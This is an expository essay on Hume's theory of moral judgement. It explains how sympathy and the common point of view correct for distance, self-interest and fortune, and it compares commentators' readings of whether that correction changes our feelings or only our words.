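# Hume's common point of view and whose interests a moral judgement should count

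## What problem was Hume trying to solve?

David Hume (1711–1776) was a Scottish philosopher who tried to explain morality from the observation of human nature, without appeal to religion. On his account, people tell virtue from vice by feeling. They feel a certain pleasure when they contemplate a generous person and a certain pain when they contemplate a treacherous one. Both feelings come from sympathy, the process by which one person's joy or distress passes to another. Hume therefore had to explain why people in quite different positions often agree about who is admirable, even though sympathy is strongest towards friends, neighbours and countrymen. His solution was the common point of view, a shared standpoint from which a judge sets aside their own interest and their closeness to anyone involved, and considers the people whom a person's character affects.

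Hume worked this out in Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) and again in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Millican (2023), in *Hume*, finds the moral theory broadly similar in both, though Hume's approach differs. In the *Treatise* he starts from a theory of how the mind works and fits moral judgement into it, while in the *Enquiry* he starts from the qualities people praise and looks for what those qualities have in common. Hume preferred the *Enquiry* and wanted readers to take it as his authoritative statement. Commentators have still mostly argued about the *Treatise*, and those studying how sympathy works have little choice, because that is where Hume explains it in detail.

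### Feeling, and what reason contributes

Hume's opponents were the moral rationalists, who thought that reason alone discovers right and wrong. Samuel Clarke, a rationalist discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, held that it is as irrational to deny that killing an innocent person is wrong as to deny that three times three is nine.

The best-known reply comes from Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of Book 3. Moral judgements move people to act or hold them back, and reason alone cannot do this. A merchant can work out by reason how much she owes, but knowing the sum will not move her to pay unless she already wants to pay her debts. So moral judgements do not come from reason alone. But the argument is weaker than its fame suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* points out that it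 seems to require that moral judgements motivate without help from any further passion, and Hume offers no support for that. The argument also seems to assume that if reason alone cannot produce action, it cannot produce anything else that does, which is doubtful.

Hume also asks the reader to picture an oak that drops an acorn, which grows into a tree, overtops its parent and kills it. The young tree stands in the same relations to its parent as a child who murders a parent does, yet nobody blames the tree. If someone objects that the tree has no will, Hume replies that a will is only a different cause of the same relations. The guilt must then lie in something other than the relations. He does not find it among the facts of the case either. If you examine a wilful murder from every side, he suggests, you will find motives, passions and thoughts, but you will not find the vice until you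 look inward and notice your own disapproval. He compares virtue and vice to colours and sounds, which the philosophers of his day took to be perceptions in the mind.

Reason still has a role in moral judgement. In *Of the General Principles of Morals*, the first section of the *Enquiry*, Hume gives the "final sentence" to feeling but adds that much reasoning must often come first, to establish the facts, draw distinctions and make comparisons. For example, someone who does not know how a policy of lending freely affects a borrower lacks the knowledge needed to feel the right thing about the lender.

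Approval, then, is a particular kind of pleasure. Good wine and good music both please us, but in different ways, and we call only the music harmonious. In *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, Hume says that the kind of pleasure that matters for morals arises only when a spectator considers a character "in general, without reference to our particular interest". An enemy's courage is bad for those who have to fight him, but they may still esteem it. Hume admits that they seldom do, because people easily confuse moral feelings with those that come from self-interest, and so most find their enemies vicious. At this early point, he has already made it a condition of approval that spectators set aside their own interests, but he has yet to explain how anybody does so.

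### How sympathy works

The explanation begins with sympathy, which for Hume is a causal mechanism that carries cheerfulness or resentment from one person to another as readily as grief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on the Emotions* stresses that he does not mean pity or compassion.

Hume describes sympathy most fully in *Of the love of fame*, a section of Book 2 of the *Treatise*. His account depends on a distinction between impressions, which are lively perceptions such as sensations and passions, and ideas, which are their fainter copies in thought. The two differ only in how lively they are. Suppose a spectator sees a man's face fall and forms an idea of his sorrow, but does not yet feel it. The spectator also has, at every moment, an extremely lively awareness of themselves. On Hume's theory, liveliness spreads from one perception to others that the mind associates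 with it, and the mind associates the sad man with the self because the two people are alike, close together, or related by blood. The idea of sorrow gains liveliness from the spectator's self-awareness until it is as lively as an impression. It is then an impression, because liveliness was the only difference, and the spectator feels sorrow.

Sympathy can also start from the causes of a feeling, before anyone shows a sign of it. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, the section of Book 3 that contains most of his theory of moral judgement, Hume imagines being present at one of the "more terrible operations of surgery", in an age without anaesthetics. Well before the first cut, the sight of the instruments laid out, the bandages in order and the irons heating, together with the anxiety of the patient and the assistants, would fill him with pity and terror. He infers from the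 preparations the pain they will lead to, and the idea of that pain is itself distressing. Whether spectators start from the causes of a feeling or from its signs, they infer the feeling rather than perceive it directly, so a bad inference would presumably yield sympathy with a feeling that nobody has.

Sympathy varies in strength. Every human being resembles every other to some degree, so sympathy can reach anyone, but feelings pass more easily between people who share a country, language or temperament, or who are near each other, related or acquainted. Hume's evidence is partly social observation. He notes that men of good family who fall into poverty often leave home and take up humble work among strangers. Their relations and their new neighbours may both despise them, but the relations are far away and the neighbours are not kin, so the contempt hurts less than it would from people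 who were both related to them and close by.

The other feature is that feeling with someone does not commit a spectator to helping them. A badly planned house displeases Hume on its owner's behalf, but he may still refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it. This lets him reconcile a sympathy wide enough to support moral judgement with the limited generosity he observes in most people. His theory requires only that a spectator feel something, however faint, about a stranger's fortunes.

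### From sympathy to approval

A spectator approves or disapproves of a person's character traits. Single actions count only as evidence of those traits, though they are better evidence than words or wishes. Hume thinks that an action affects our feelings about a person if it reveals settled kindness or malice, but not if it comes from nothing durable in them.

On Hume's account, when a spectator contemplates a trait that tends to bring someone pleasure or benefit, the spectator forms an idea of that pleasure. Sympathy enlivens the idea, and the spectator feels pleased at the character from which the pleasure comes. This feeling is approval. Hume tests the account on a man whose chief merit is skill in business, and who has got himself out of great difficulties by prudence. The man is a stranger and his success does Hume no good, yet Hume esteems him at once. Hume can find nothing except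 sympathy that would make the stranger's success agreeable to someone with no stake in it.

The example also shows that traits can earn approval by benefiting the person who has them. Hume counts four sources of approval: a trait may be useful to others, useful to its possessor, immediately agreeable to others, or immediately agreeable to its possessor. In the conclusion of the *Enquiry*, he illustrates them with a conversation about Cleanthes, a young man who has married the daughter of one of those present. One guest congratulates the father on a son-in-law who treats everybody fairly and kindly. Another mentions Cleanthes's hard work at the law and quick grasp of business, and predicts a great career for him. A third has met him in company and found him witty without affectation. A fourth, who knows him better, praises a serenity that has carried him through severe misfortunes. Each guest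 names a different source, and together they describe what Hume considers a model of virtue.

Hume's list is a generalisation from what people approve of, not a definition of virtue, so a counterexample could in principle refute it. In practice, he is less open to counterexamples. Many people have admired fasting, celibacy and self-denial, but Hume counts these "monkish virtues" as vices because they are neither useful nor agreeable to anyone. He says their admirers are judging under the influence of superstition. He may be right, but he is then using the list to correct some of the judgements from which he drew it.

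In the *Treatise*, though not explicitly in the *Enquiry*, Hume also distinguishes natural from artificial virtues by how they do good. Natural virtues, such as kindness or clemency, need no convention, and each act of kindness usually helps a particular person. Artificial virtues, such as respect for property, promise-keeping and allegiance to government, depend on a convention, and a single act that conforms to it may do harm. For example, judges sometimes take from a poor man to give to a rich one, or give the earnings of the industrious to the dissolute. People still approve of justice because the whole scheme is beneficial.

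Hume uses the artificial virtues as a kind of test case for whether sympathy can produce moral approval. These virtues exist only because they serve society, so only that service could explain why people esteem them. If the spectator has no friends or interests in the society, its good can please him only through sympathy. If sympathy is strong enough to produce approval here, where the benefits are diffuse, Hume sees no reason to look for another cause for the approval of generosity, where the spectator can picture the person being helped.

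### The two objections

Hume raises two difficulties for his own theory. The first and more serious is the variability objection. If esteem for a trait came from sympathy with those who benefit from it, esteem would rise and fall with sympathy. We sympathize more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with countrymen than with foreigners. But an English spectator gives the same esteem to the same qualities whether they are in England or in China. On this objection, esteem must come from something other than sympathy, because it stays the same when sympathy varies.

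Hume cannot answer the objection by denying that sympathy varies. In his account, resemblance and nearness turn an idea of someone's feeling into the feeling itself, so he could not drop them without giving up his explanation of sympathy. The other premise, that esteem holds steady, is more open to doubt. Millican warns that people can agree in their moral words while disagreeing a good deal in substance. Everyone condemns excessive pride, for instance, but they can mean very different amounts by "excessive". Hume thought a healthy measure of pride one of the most useful things a person can have, while the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas took the sin of pride to include a refusal to submit to God. There may therefore be less agreement to explain than Hume supposed. But the objection needs only the weaker premise that people often grant a stranger is as honest as their friend while caring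 far more about the friend. A theory that derives esteem from sympathy has to account for that.

The second objection starts from Hume's phrase "Virtue in rags is still virtue". A generous man shut in a dungeon or stranded in a desert can help nobody. If approval comes from sharing the pleasure of those whom a trait benefits, his generosity produces no such pleasure to share. According to the objection, a means that never achieves its end can take no merit from that end. Yet people who learn of the man's character esteem him for it.

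Hume's answer to both is that spectators correct their first reactions, in one case for their own position and in the other for the bad luck of the person they are judging. This raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is where spectators should judge from, that is, which of their own circumstances, such as friendship, nationality or a quarrel with the person, they should set aside. The second is whose good the judgement should count once they have done so.

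Even a judge with no personal stake must decide whose interests to count. A sea captain might be generous to his crew and family but ruin the fishermen of a distant port, whom he never meets, by fouling their waters. Two judges who are strangers to everyone involved and have nothing to gain or lose could still disagree about him. One might admire him for how he treats the people he deals with, while the other also counts the fishermen and does not admire him. Hume's wording gives some support to each judge, since within a single section he writes of sympathy with those who have "any commerce" with a person and of a character's tendency "to the good of mankind".

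## How does the common point of view correct a moral judgement?

Hume begins his answer to the variability objection by claiming, too strongly, that it counts equally against every rival theory. Nobody can take the same lively pleasure in the virtues of someone who lived in Greece two thousand years ago as in those of a close friend, whatever the source of that pleasure. So anyone who bases morality on feeling has to explain why esteem stays constant when feeling does not. But a rationalist such as Clarke could reply that a proof that an ancient murder was wrong is as strong as a proof about a recent one. Hume would answer that he has already refuted rationalism, so this part of his reply depends on that refutation. The rest of his reply describes how people actually keep their esteem constant, which does not depend on what his rivals can explain.

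### Why private viewpoints produce contradictions

Suppose a magistrate closes a rowdy tavern. The people next door sleep better and call him an excellent man, while the owner's family calls him a tyrant. If each side means only that he has helped or harmed them, neither can give the other a reason to reconsider. If the owner's daughter later marries into the family next door, she may have to change her opinion of the magistrate even though nothing about him has changed.

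Hume argues that people who judge only from their own position contradict one another, because each stands in a different position towards others. They also contradict their own earlier opinions, because their positions keep changing, as when a distant stranger soon becomes a familiar acquaintance. Such people could never converse "on any reasonable terms". In *Why Utility pleases*, the fifth section of the *Enquiry*, Hume connects this with language. Words of praise and blame are for everyone's use, and they could not serve that purpose if each speaker applied them to whatever benefited himself.

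We correct a moral judgement by judging from what Hume calls "steady and general points of view", whatever our present situation. Goodine (2012), in *Of The Standard of Sentiments*, takes "steady" to mean that the same judge can return to the viewpoint at different times, and "general" to mean that other people can take it up too. A man who always judged others by what they did for his family would have a fairly steady viewpoint, but he could not expect outsiders to share it.

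Towards the end of the same section of the *Treatise*, Hume argues by elimination for the common point of view. Spectators have different interests and pleasures, so no spectator's own interest could give them all a standard. The interests that look the same to every spectator are those of the person judged and of the people connected with that person. The magistrate's neighbours gained their sleep and the owner lost his living, and a visitor from another county can recognise both facts as well as they can. The argument rules out a standard based on the judge's own stake, but it does not settle how far the connection should reach, because the interests of mankind at large would also look the same to everyone.

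### Leaving one's own position

A spectator who takes this viewpoint must disregard their own gains and losses. Hume considers a man who opposes us in something we want because his own interest is at stake. We naturally blame him, but we correct this reaction by reflecting that some selfishness is part of human nature and that we should expect it in anybody. This reflection also affects how much selfishness a judge will excuse. A judge would not blame a buyer for outbidding a rival for a house, even if the rival is furious, but would blame a buyer who burned the house down to keep the rival from having it, because that is far more selfish than we expect people to be.

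In the *Enquiry*, Hume tells of an Athenian statesman who had an able opponent banished, then secretly followed him to offer money and comfort. The exile lamented having to leave a city where even his enemies were so generous. The story is imperfect evidence that people can approve of an opponent, because the exile was being offered money at the time. The reaction of the story's readers is better evidence, because they gain nothing from the gesture and still admire it after learning that it happened two thousand years ago.

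The spectator must also count the pleasures and pains of the people affected without regard to whether they are acquaintances or strangers, countrymen or foreigners. Hume says that once judges have left their own position, they can find no better one than sympathy with the people who deal with the person they are judging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the common point of view, at least for natural virtues and vices, as a combination of all these people's close-up perspectives. To judge a schoolmaster, for example, a spectator would sympathise in turn with his pupils, his colleagues and his family. The schoolmaster's own happiness counts too, because Hume includes the interest of the person judged.

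Hume offers a test of character in *Of the other virtues and vices*, the third part of Book 3. When people list someone's good qualities, they mention whatever makes him a good companion, friend, master, husband or father. If I could wish to stand in every relation of life to him, his character is to that extent perfect, and it is entirely perfect if he does as well by himself as by others. An indulgent father who cheats his customers fails the test, even if his children never find out.

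In this test, I consider how I would like to be the man's customer. The test is best read as a way of finding out how he treats people in each position, because Hume denies that approval comes from imagined self-interest. If I imagine being his customer, I notice what his customers suffer, and I disapprove out of sympathy with them. Some philosophers who traced all approval to self-love had suggested that we admire the ancients by imagining what we would have gained from living among them. Hume replies that an interest we know to be imaginary cannot produce a real feeling, especially when our real interest is in plain view and may even be opposed to it. He admits that a man at the edge of a precipice trembles although he knows he is safe. But people soon get used to heights and stop trembling, whereas practice in judging character makes their moral feelings finer.

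### The comparison with sight

A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than it does close up. Hume observes that we still judge it to be just as beautiful, because we know how it would affect us if it were nearer. In the *Enquiry*, he uses size for the comparison instead. An object twice as far away casts an image half as large on the eye, yet we judge it to be the same size because we know the image would grow if we approached.

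The face is a better example for Hume's purposes than the size of an object, which anyone can measure with a ruler however large or small the object looks. Hume denies that virtue is a fact of that sort. He thinks beauty depends on the pleasure it gives, so the face shows how a quality that depends on a feeling can stay constant while the feeling comes and goes. *Hume on the Artificial Virtues* (2014) makes the same point with colour. Just as a thing can look blue without our judging it to be blue, we can feel approval of someone without judging her to be virtuous. The standard for the judgement is what we feel in a privileged set of circumstances.

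People can often make such corrections without moving. A coin looks oval from across a table, but Goodine judges it to be round because he has seen it from above. He has never seen the pitcher's mound at his local baseball stadium from above and never will, but he can imagine how it would look because he has seen it from many oblique angles. People who judge historical figures must always rely on imagination in this way, since they cannot meet the dead. Goodine also thinks the comparison with the senses is risky for Hume. When we see that something is round or blue, we learn a fact about it through experience, and Hume denies that we discover vice in that way.

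Hume's main example compares a diligent and faithful servant with Marcus Brutus, a Roman who helped kill Julius Caesar and whom Hume calls a "renown'd patriot". The servant's employer may feel more love and kindness for him than for Brutus. But Hume says the employer does not therefore call the servant more praiseworthy, because he knows that he would feel far more affection and admiration for Brutus if Brutus were as near to him as the servant is.

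Suppose, as an illustration that is not Hume's, that the approval a judge feels equals the good effect of a person's character multiplied by that person's closeness to the judge.

| | Good effect | Closeness | Felt approval | Approval at equal closeness (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servant | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Brutus | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |

The employer feels twice as much for the servant as for Brutus, but would feel much more for Brutus if both were equally close. The employer can choose any closeness, provided that it is the same for both. At 0.5 the figures would be 2 for the servant and 5 for Brutus, which is the same ratio. This assumes that distance weakens every feeling in the same proportion. If distance weakened admiration for courage less than it weakened affection for kindness, the ranking could depend on where the judge imagined standing. Hume does not discuss this possibility,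 though his example of the face suggests that he would choose a close view.

The employer also sees the servant's work every day, but knows Brutus only from what historians have written. If they flattered Brutus and his true figure is 3, an employer who corrects for distance will rank Brutus first when he belongs second. The employer also benefits from the servant's diligence, so some of his warmth toward the servant may be gratitude for his own comfort. He has to discount that as well as the servant's closeness.

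The *Enquiry* has a parallel case in which the two people have equal merit. According to Hume, we feel a more passionate regard for a statesman who serves our own country in our own time than for one who did good in a distant age or a remote nation. The distant good has less connection with us, so it seems more obscure and arouses a fainter sympathy. But we can still admit the merit is equally great. If both statesmen had an effect of 10, at the same two levels of closeness as before, a spectator would feel 10 for one and 2 for the other but would judge them equal. Here the spectator has to correct for distance from the people who benefited as well as from the statesman.

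A skilled writer can make distant people seem closer. Hume notes that Suetonius and Tacitus, two historians of Rome, both convince their readers that Nero was cruel and depraved. Suetonius relates the facts coldly, while Tacitus shows brave men going to their deaths as their friends and relations grieve, so his readers feel far more indignation. Hume does not list eloquence among the things a judge should correct for, but by his own reasoning a judge ought to allow for it, since Nero's character is the same in both books. He does say that praise and blame vary with the judge's current state of mind, and that we disregard this variation too in our general decisions. For example, an employer who has slept badly may find his servant irritating without thinking him any less faithful.

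### Virtue in rags

The case of the generous man in a dungeon, whose kindness no longer pleases anyone, needs a different treatment because the accident happened to the person being judged.

Hume replies that a thing can please us if it is complete in itself, even when something outside it prevents it from working. A well-planned house pleases us even if we know that nobody will ever live in it. We enjoy the thought of fertile soil and a mild climate in an uninhabited country, and we call a man with strong limbs handsome even if he will spend his life in prison. In each case the imagination passes from the cause to its usual effect and overlooks whatever is missing. We can have the resulting feelings without believing that the effect will occur. A sentence that is hard to pronounce can grate even on a silent reader, who imagines a speaker's discomfort though nobody is speaking.

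The imagination makes this move because of what Hume calls general rules. Chamberlain, in *Hume's "General Rules"*, argues that the name is misleading and that they are beliefs about causes and effects, formed so quickly that reasoning cannot prevent them. Hume's example is a man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage. He knows the bars will hold him, but he has so often found that unsupported things fall that the sight of the drop gives him a lively idea of falling before he can reason about it. Similarly, experience has taught us that kindness gives pleasure, so the thought of a kind man brings to mind the pleasure of people he might help, even if he is alone in a cell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the spectator sympathises with what people would feel if the trait could operate as it ordinarily does.

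General rules explain why a spectator approves of the prisoner at all, but not why the prisoner earns as much esteem as a generous man at liberty. Hume concedes that the free man, who actually helps people, gives spectators a stronger pleasure and a livelier sympathy. Spectators then make a further correction, like the one for distance. They know that a change of fortune could leave the free man equally powerless, so they separate his fortune from his disposition as far as they can, and do not call him more virtuous than the prisoner. In the *Enquiry*, Hume explains the equal praise by this separation alone, which he describes as an easy and necessary effort of thought. He compares people to peach trees. We call one tree better than another because it produces more or better fruit, and we would say the same if snails had eaten the peaches before they ripened.

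General rules are an awkward basis for a moral standard, because Hume also blames them for prejudice. Chamberlain quotes his example of people who remain convinced that an Irishman cannot have wit even while one is being witty in front of them. General rules also make people esteem a rich woman because wealth usually brings happiness, even though they know she is too bad-tempered to enjoy her money. UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* quote his admission that we can correct the errors of general rules only by following general rules.

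Still, Hume can treat these cases differently. The prejudiced listener is wrong about the Irishman's character and can hear the evidence that he is wrong. A spectator who admires the prisoner may be right about his character, since only his circumstances are unusual. The rich woman's wealth is a matter of fortune, while the temper that spoils it is part of her disposition. If spectators separate fortune from disposition, they will keep their esteem for the prisoner but have no reason to esteem the woman for being rich. However, they need a way to tell the two apart. If a man has always been poor and has never given anything away, spectators cannot tell from the general rule that kindness causes pleasure whether he is generous but unlucky or just stingy.

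### What the correction leaves in place

A judge who takes up the common point of view corrects for their own interest, their distance from the people involved, their passing mood and the luck of the person judged. The judgement still rests on feeling. Hume says that reflection corrects how objects appear to the senses, but that this appearance remains the original standard by which we judge them. In the same way, a judge who corrects for distance still has to care whether people flourish or suffer, because the correction adjusts a feeling they already have.

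The judge still expects only ordinary generosity of the person judged. Hume says experience shows that people's generosity seldom extends beyond their friends, family and country. The judge therefore assesses a man's character by how useful he is within the "narrow circle" in which he moves.

It is harder to justify leaving the influence of the judge's own temperament uncorrected. Hume remarks that people naturally approve of the characters most like their own. A mild and affectionate person includes more kindness in their idea of perfect virtue, while a bold and enterprising person values a certain loftiness of mind more highly. They could differ in this way even when judging a stranger from whom neither has anything to gain. Hume attributes the difference to sympathy, since people sympathise more easily with those who resemble them, but he does not say here that judges correct for it as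 they do for distance.

Military heroes raise a similar difficulty. Most people admire them, but those who reflect coolly remember the sacked cities and ruined provinces, and admire them less. Hume says that even these critics cannot help admiring the hero when they focus on him, because a more immediate sympathy with him overpowers the pain they feel for his victims. The victims are among the people his character affects, so the common point of view ought to include them. But a judge with no stake in the matter may still find the hero easier to picture than the thousands he has harmed.

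Even after a judge has made every correction, his passions often don't change to match his judgement. Hume admits that people seldom heartily love what is far away and does them no good, and that they rarely forgive someone who stands in their way, however justified he is. In the *Enquiry*, he compares virtue in an old history to a fixed star. To the eye of reason it may be as bright as the midday sun, but it is so far away that it gives us neither light nor heat.

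People commonly describe this failure by saying that reason requires impartiality but their passions will not obey. Hume can accept this description without conceding anything to the rationalists, because he thinks "reason" here means a calm, general passion based on a distant view of things. He is less clear about how strong this calm passion is. In his reply to the variability objection, he says that sympathy with the people affected is fainter than self-interest and has less influence on our love and hatred. Later in the same section, he says that because their interests are more constant and universal than our own, they counterbalance our own "even in practice". Perhaps he means that a weak but steady feeling can prevail in the long run over strong ones that keep changing, though he does not explain how.

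Hume makes the more modest claim in both books that the corrected notions of virtue and vice are enough for conversation, the pulpit, the theatre and the schools. They could be enough even if people's feelings hardly changed. Hume says that experience teaches us to correct our sentiments, "or at least" our language where the sentiments are too stubborn to alter.

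## Does the correction change our feelings or only our words?

Hume's "or at least" leaves it unclear what happens when a judge's feelings resist correction. Suppose a woman adores her brother, who is charming to her but bullies the clerks in his office. She takes up the common point of view and calls him a bully. She may now feel some disapproval of him, or she may feel exactly what she felt before and call him a bully only because she has worked out how he would strike someone who had to work for him. Hume allows for both outcomes, but only the first seems to fit his theory. He holds that we tell virtue from vice by feeling, and in the second case the sister has recognised a vice without feeling anything about it.

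### Predicting a feeling or having one

Cohon (1997), in *The common point of view in Hume's ethics*, raises two difficulties for Hume here. One is that the sister is never in the clerks' position. She infers from her brother's conduct what she would feel if she were, much as she might infer from the glow of a stove that it would burn her. Hume assigns such inferences about causes and effects to reason. If a corrected judgement is a belief reached this way, then reason makes the judgement, which Hume denies it can do.

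This worry has a basis in Hume's own wording. He says that we blame a bad action in an old history as much as one done in our neighbourhood the other day. By this he means that we "know from reflection" that the old action would arouse equally strong disapproval if it were in the same position as the recent one. On this explanation, blaming the two equally means knowing how strongly we would disapprove of the old action, even though we do not feel disapproval that strong.

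Some commentators accept that consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four accounts of what Hume takes a moral evaluation to be. On two of them, it is a factual claim, either about what spectators feel or would feel from the common point of view, or about a trait's power to make a suitable spectator approve. Others take the evaluation to be a feeling or the expression of one. Cohon distinguishes the feeling from a moral belief that can be true or false.

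The other difficulty is why anyone would take up the common point of view. Hume holds that passions do not represent anything, so the sister's affection for her brother cannot be more or less accurate, as a portrait of him could be. He therefore cannot recommend the common point of view as a way to make her feeling more accurate. He says that without it we would contradict one another and could not converse, but it is hard to see how two feelings could contradict each other. One guest can enjoy a soup that another dislikes without either having said anything false.

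Cohon answers the first difficulty by arguing that people who reflect on a character from the common point of view actually feel approval or disapproval each time. This new feeling may merge with the one they already had and alter it. If it does not, they have two feelings about the same person, so the sister both loves her brother and disapproves of him.

To answer the second, Cohon argues that people who morally evaluate a trait also form a belief about the love and hatred, or pride and shame, that it will produce. These beliefs can be false or contradict one another. If the sister judges only from her own position, she will expect new clerks to like her brother, while his present clerks will expect them to loathe him, and they cannot all be right. If she then recommends him to run a friend's business, her mistake will do the friend considerable harm. On Cohon's account, we take up the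 common point of view to make such beliefs true and consistent and to avoid such practical trouble.

Both parts of the solution have some support in the *Treatise*. Hume treats virtue as equivalent to a quality of mind's "power of producing love or pride", and people can have true or false beliefs about that power. He also says that the interests of the person judged and of those connected with that person "alone produce that particular feeling" on which moral distinctions depend, so he seems to think the feeling really occurs. But the old crime remains awkward for Cohon. If reflecting on an ancient murder produces only faint disapproval, the belief must be what makes us blame the murderer as much as we would blame a recent one. The feeling would be real, but we would still rely on a prediction to know how much blame the murderer deserves.

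Cohon (2019), in *Moral Sentiments in Hume and Adam Smith*, describes how the feeling itself might change. A spectator first shares the pain of one person who has been hurt, then sympathises with everyone else the trait affects, including the person judged, and this may alter the spectator's overall feeling. Cohon also gives a problem case for Hume, in which Roland is bitterly disappointed at losing a promotion to Abigail, who worked much harder out of ambition and won it fairly. Hume's causal account seems to imply that a spectator who shares Roland's disappointment will blame Abigail, but we wouldn't blame her. Wider sympathy may be part of the answer, since a spectator who also considers Abigail's success and the people who benefit from her work has less reason to feel displeased with her. But it would not help if Roland's misery outweighed their gains.

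Other commentators question whether the first reaction is a moral feeling at all. Stewart (1976), in *The Moral Point of View*, reads Hume as holding that moral feelings cannot arise until someone takes a general point of view. Korsgaard (2008), in *The General Point of View*, uses a similar idea against Hume's explanation of why we take up the common point of view. If we make no moral judgements until we have taken it up, she argues, we cannot take it up to remove contradictions between them. She thinks we do so to see people as agents with characters, whom we can love. On either reading, the sister's original fondness was never moral approval, so she has nothing moral to correct. But Hume writes of "sentiments of blame" that arise naturally when someone opposes us and that we then correct by reflection, so he seems willing to call a reaction blame before anyone has corrected it.

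### Approval that needs no correction

In *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the "Common Point of View"* (2022), Chamberlain rejects the assumption, shared by most of these readings, that without the common point of view we would feel less moral approval of distant people than of near ones. He argues that, on Hume's theory, from the start we approve of a kind person in China as much as one in England.

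Chamberlain begins with the generous man in the dungeon, whom we esteem because we associate kindness with pleasure. He thinks every moral judgement depends on an association of this kind, so the strength of our approval depends only on how much happiness we associate with that type of trait. It doesn't matter who has the trait, how far away they live, or whether it did any good on this occasion. He cites Hume's view that we approve of an honest wish to repay a loan even to a "miser, or a seditious bigot", where repayment may harm everyone concerned. We approve because we associate honesty in general with its benefits.

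Chamberlain must then explain why approval should be steady when love and hatred are not. He relies on Hume's distinction between calm and violent passions. A violent passion agitates us, while a calm one produces little emotion, so we know it more by its effects than by how it feels. A calm passion need not be weak. For example, a settled wish to stay healthy may outweigh a violent craving for another drink.

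Chamberlain argues that detailed, particular ideas cause violent passions, and that general ones cause only calm passions. His evidence is Hume's discussion of a vote in ancient Athens. The citizens rejected a proposed action, knowing only that it would greatly benefit them and that it was unjust. Hume thinks they were tempted less violently than they would have been if they had known all the circumstances, because they thought of the benefit only as an advantage of some kind. Chamberlain suggests that, in the same way, we feel a calm approval when we think of somebody's motive simply as a case of kindness, and that anyone else who classifies it as kindness will feel this approval too. If we dwell on what this person has done for us, we may also feel a violent love, which others need not share.

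A calm passion can exist alongside a violent one that opposes it. Hume says that people find an enemy city's fortifications beautiful for their strength, even though they want them destroyed. Such feelings, he says, "may often be contrary, without destroying each other". On Chamberlain's reading, the sister can feel a violent love for her brother and a calm disapproval of his bullying at the same time. She will disapprove as soon as she thinks of his conduct as cruelty, without needing to imagine herself among the clerks.

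Someone judging a person's character must still use reasoning to decide which trait he has before she can respond to it. Chamberlain imagines a colleague who refuses to spend any money on social activities. I think he is prudent, and I approve. You point out that he also takes very little interest in other people, and I come to think that he is selfish, so I disapprove. My feeling changed automatically when I reclassified his trait, without my correcting the first feeling for distance or bias.

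Reasoning can also change what we associate with a whole class of actions. In an example Chamberlain takes from Hume, people who believe that luxury leads to sedition and the loss of liberty will approve of a politician who taxes it heavily. If they come to believe that luxury improves society, they will disapprove of the same politician.

Chamberlain's reading removes the sister's bias from her moral feelings, but it could come back when she classifies her brother's conduct. Her affection may lead her to call him "firm" with his clerks. If so, she will calmly approve of a trait that the clerks calmly condemn. To correct this, she might well have to imagine what it is like to work for her brother, which Chamberlain says is unnecessary.

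Chamberlain interprets the common point of view in the *Enquiry* as a way of speaking. Hume observes there that a man who calls someone his enemy or rival speaks the "language of self-love", whereas a man who calls someone vicious or depraved expects his hearers to share his feeling. On this reading, taking up the common point of view means expressing only our calm moral feelings in our public evaluations. The correction therefore changes only our words, so that they express a feeling we already had.

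### The passages about correction

Chamberlain is unsure whether Hume meant to say in the *Treatise* that we correct our moral feelings, and argues only that Hume could not have said so consistently. He finds two passages that suggest Hume did mean it. One is the comparison of the old crime with the recent one, which implies that disapproval itself is weaker at a distance. The other is in the discussion of the prisoner, where Hume mentions correcting "the different sentiments of virtue, which proceed from its different distances from ourselves". Chamberlain points out that elsewhere the feelings that vary are often ones like love, kindness and admiration. The employer feels these for his servant and for Brutus, and they need not be moral.

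The *Treatise* contains more evidence against Chamberlain than these two passages. At the start of his reply to the variability objection, Hume says that our approval of moral qualities comes entirely from "a moral taste" and from feelings of pleasure or disgust. He immediately adds that "those sentiments" must vary with distance, wherever they come from. In the next paragraph he says that "all sentiments of blame or praise are variable". Both remarks are about moral feelings, and Hume makes them as he introduces the correction. Chamberlain can reply that Hume is contradicting his own account of how approval arises. But Chamberlain, not Hume, extends that account from the prisoner to every case. Hume says that general rules always influence the imagination, which does not rule out other influences on how strongly we approve. So the *Treatise* better supports the usual reading, on which we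 correct moral feelings that vary.

The *Enquiry* supports Chamberlain better. Hume says there that we feel a "more passionate regard" for a statesman who serves our own country than for a distant one, and this regard could easily be a violent passion rather than moral approval. But he also says that judgement "corrects the inequalities of our internal emotions and perceptions", and in a note he includes "lively sentiments of love and approbation" among the things we correct for.

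Chamberlain thinks both phrases are misleading. He argues that by "judgement" Hume does not mean reasoning. Later in the *Enquiry*, Hume discusses people who resist a nearby temptation for the sake of a distant good. Others credit them with obeying reason, but Hume says such decisions are "really the result of our calm passions and propensities". This is good evidence that Hume could have been using "judgement" just as loosely about the statesmen. Chamberlain's reply about the note is less convincing. He takes "lively" to show that Hume has only violent, non-moral feelings in mind, but Hume names approval as one of the lively feelings. If approval is always calm, there should be no lively approval to correct for.

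The comparison with sight also fits Chamberlain's reading poorly. He accepts that we keep calling a mountain large as we approach it because we believe throughout that it is large, but he says that in the moral case a feeling stays constant. The parallel would be closer if a belief about what we would feel stayed constant instead, which is the view that led to Cohon's first difficulty.

Chamberlain also endorses the argument of William Davie, another commentator on Hume, that we find nothing like a correction of our first moral feelings in common experience. But if calm passions are hard to notice, people could easily fail to notice a change in one. *Imperceptible Impressions and Disorder in the Soul* offers a different account, on which we do feel calm passions, but they don't disrupt our usual ways of thinking as violent ones do. Even on that account, people confuse calm passions with reason.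 The sister could therefore find it hard to tell by introspection whether she calmly disapproves of her brother or merely believes that she would if she worked for him.

### What a corrected judgement can move us to do

The dispute matters for Hume's best-known argument against the rationalists, which depends on the claim that moral judgements move people to act and that reason alone cannot. If the corrected judgement, which Hume treats as the standard, is merely a belief that reason produces, on his own principles it should not be able to move anyone by itself.

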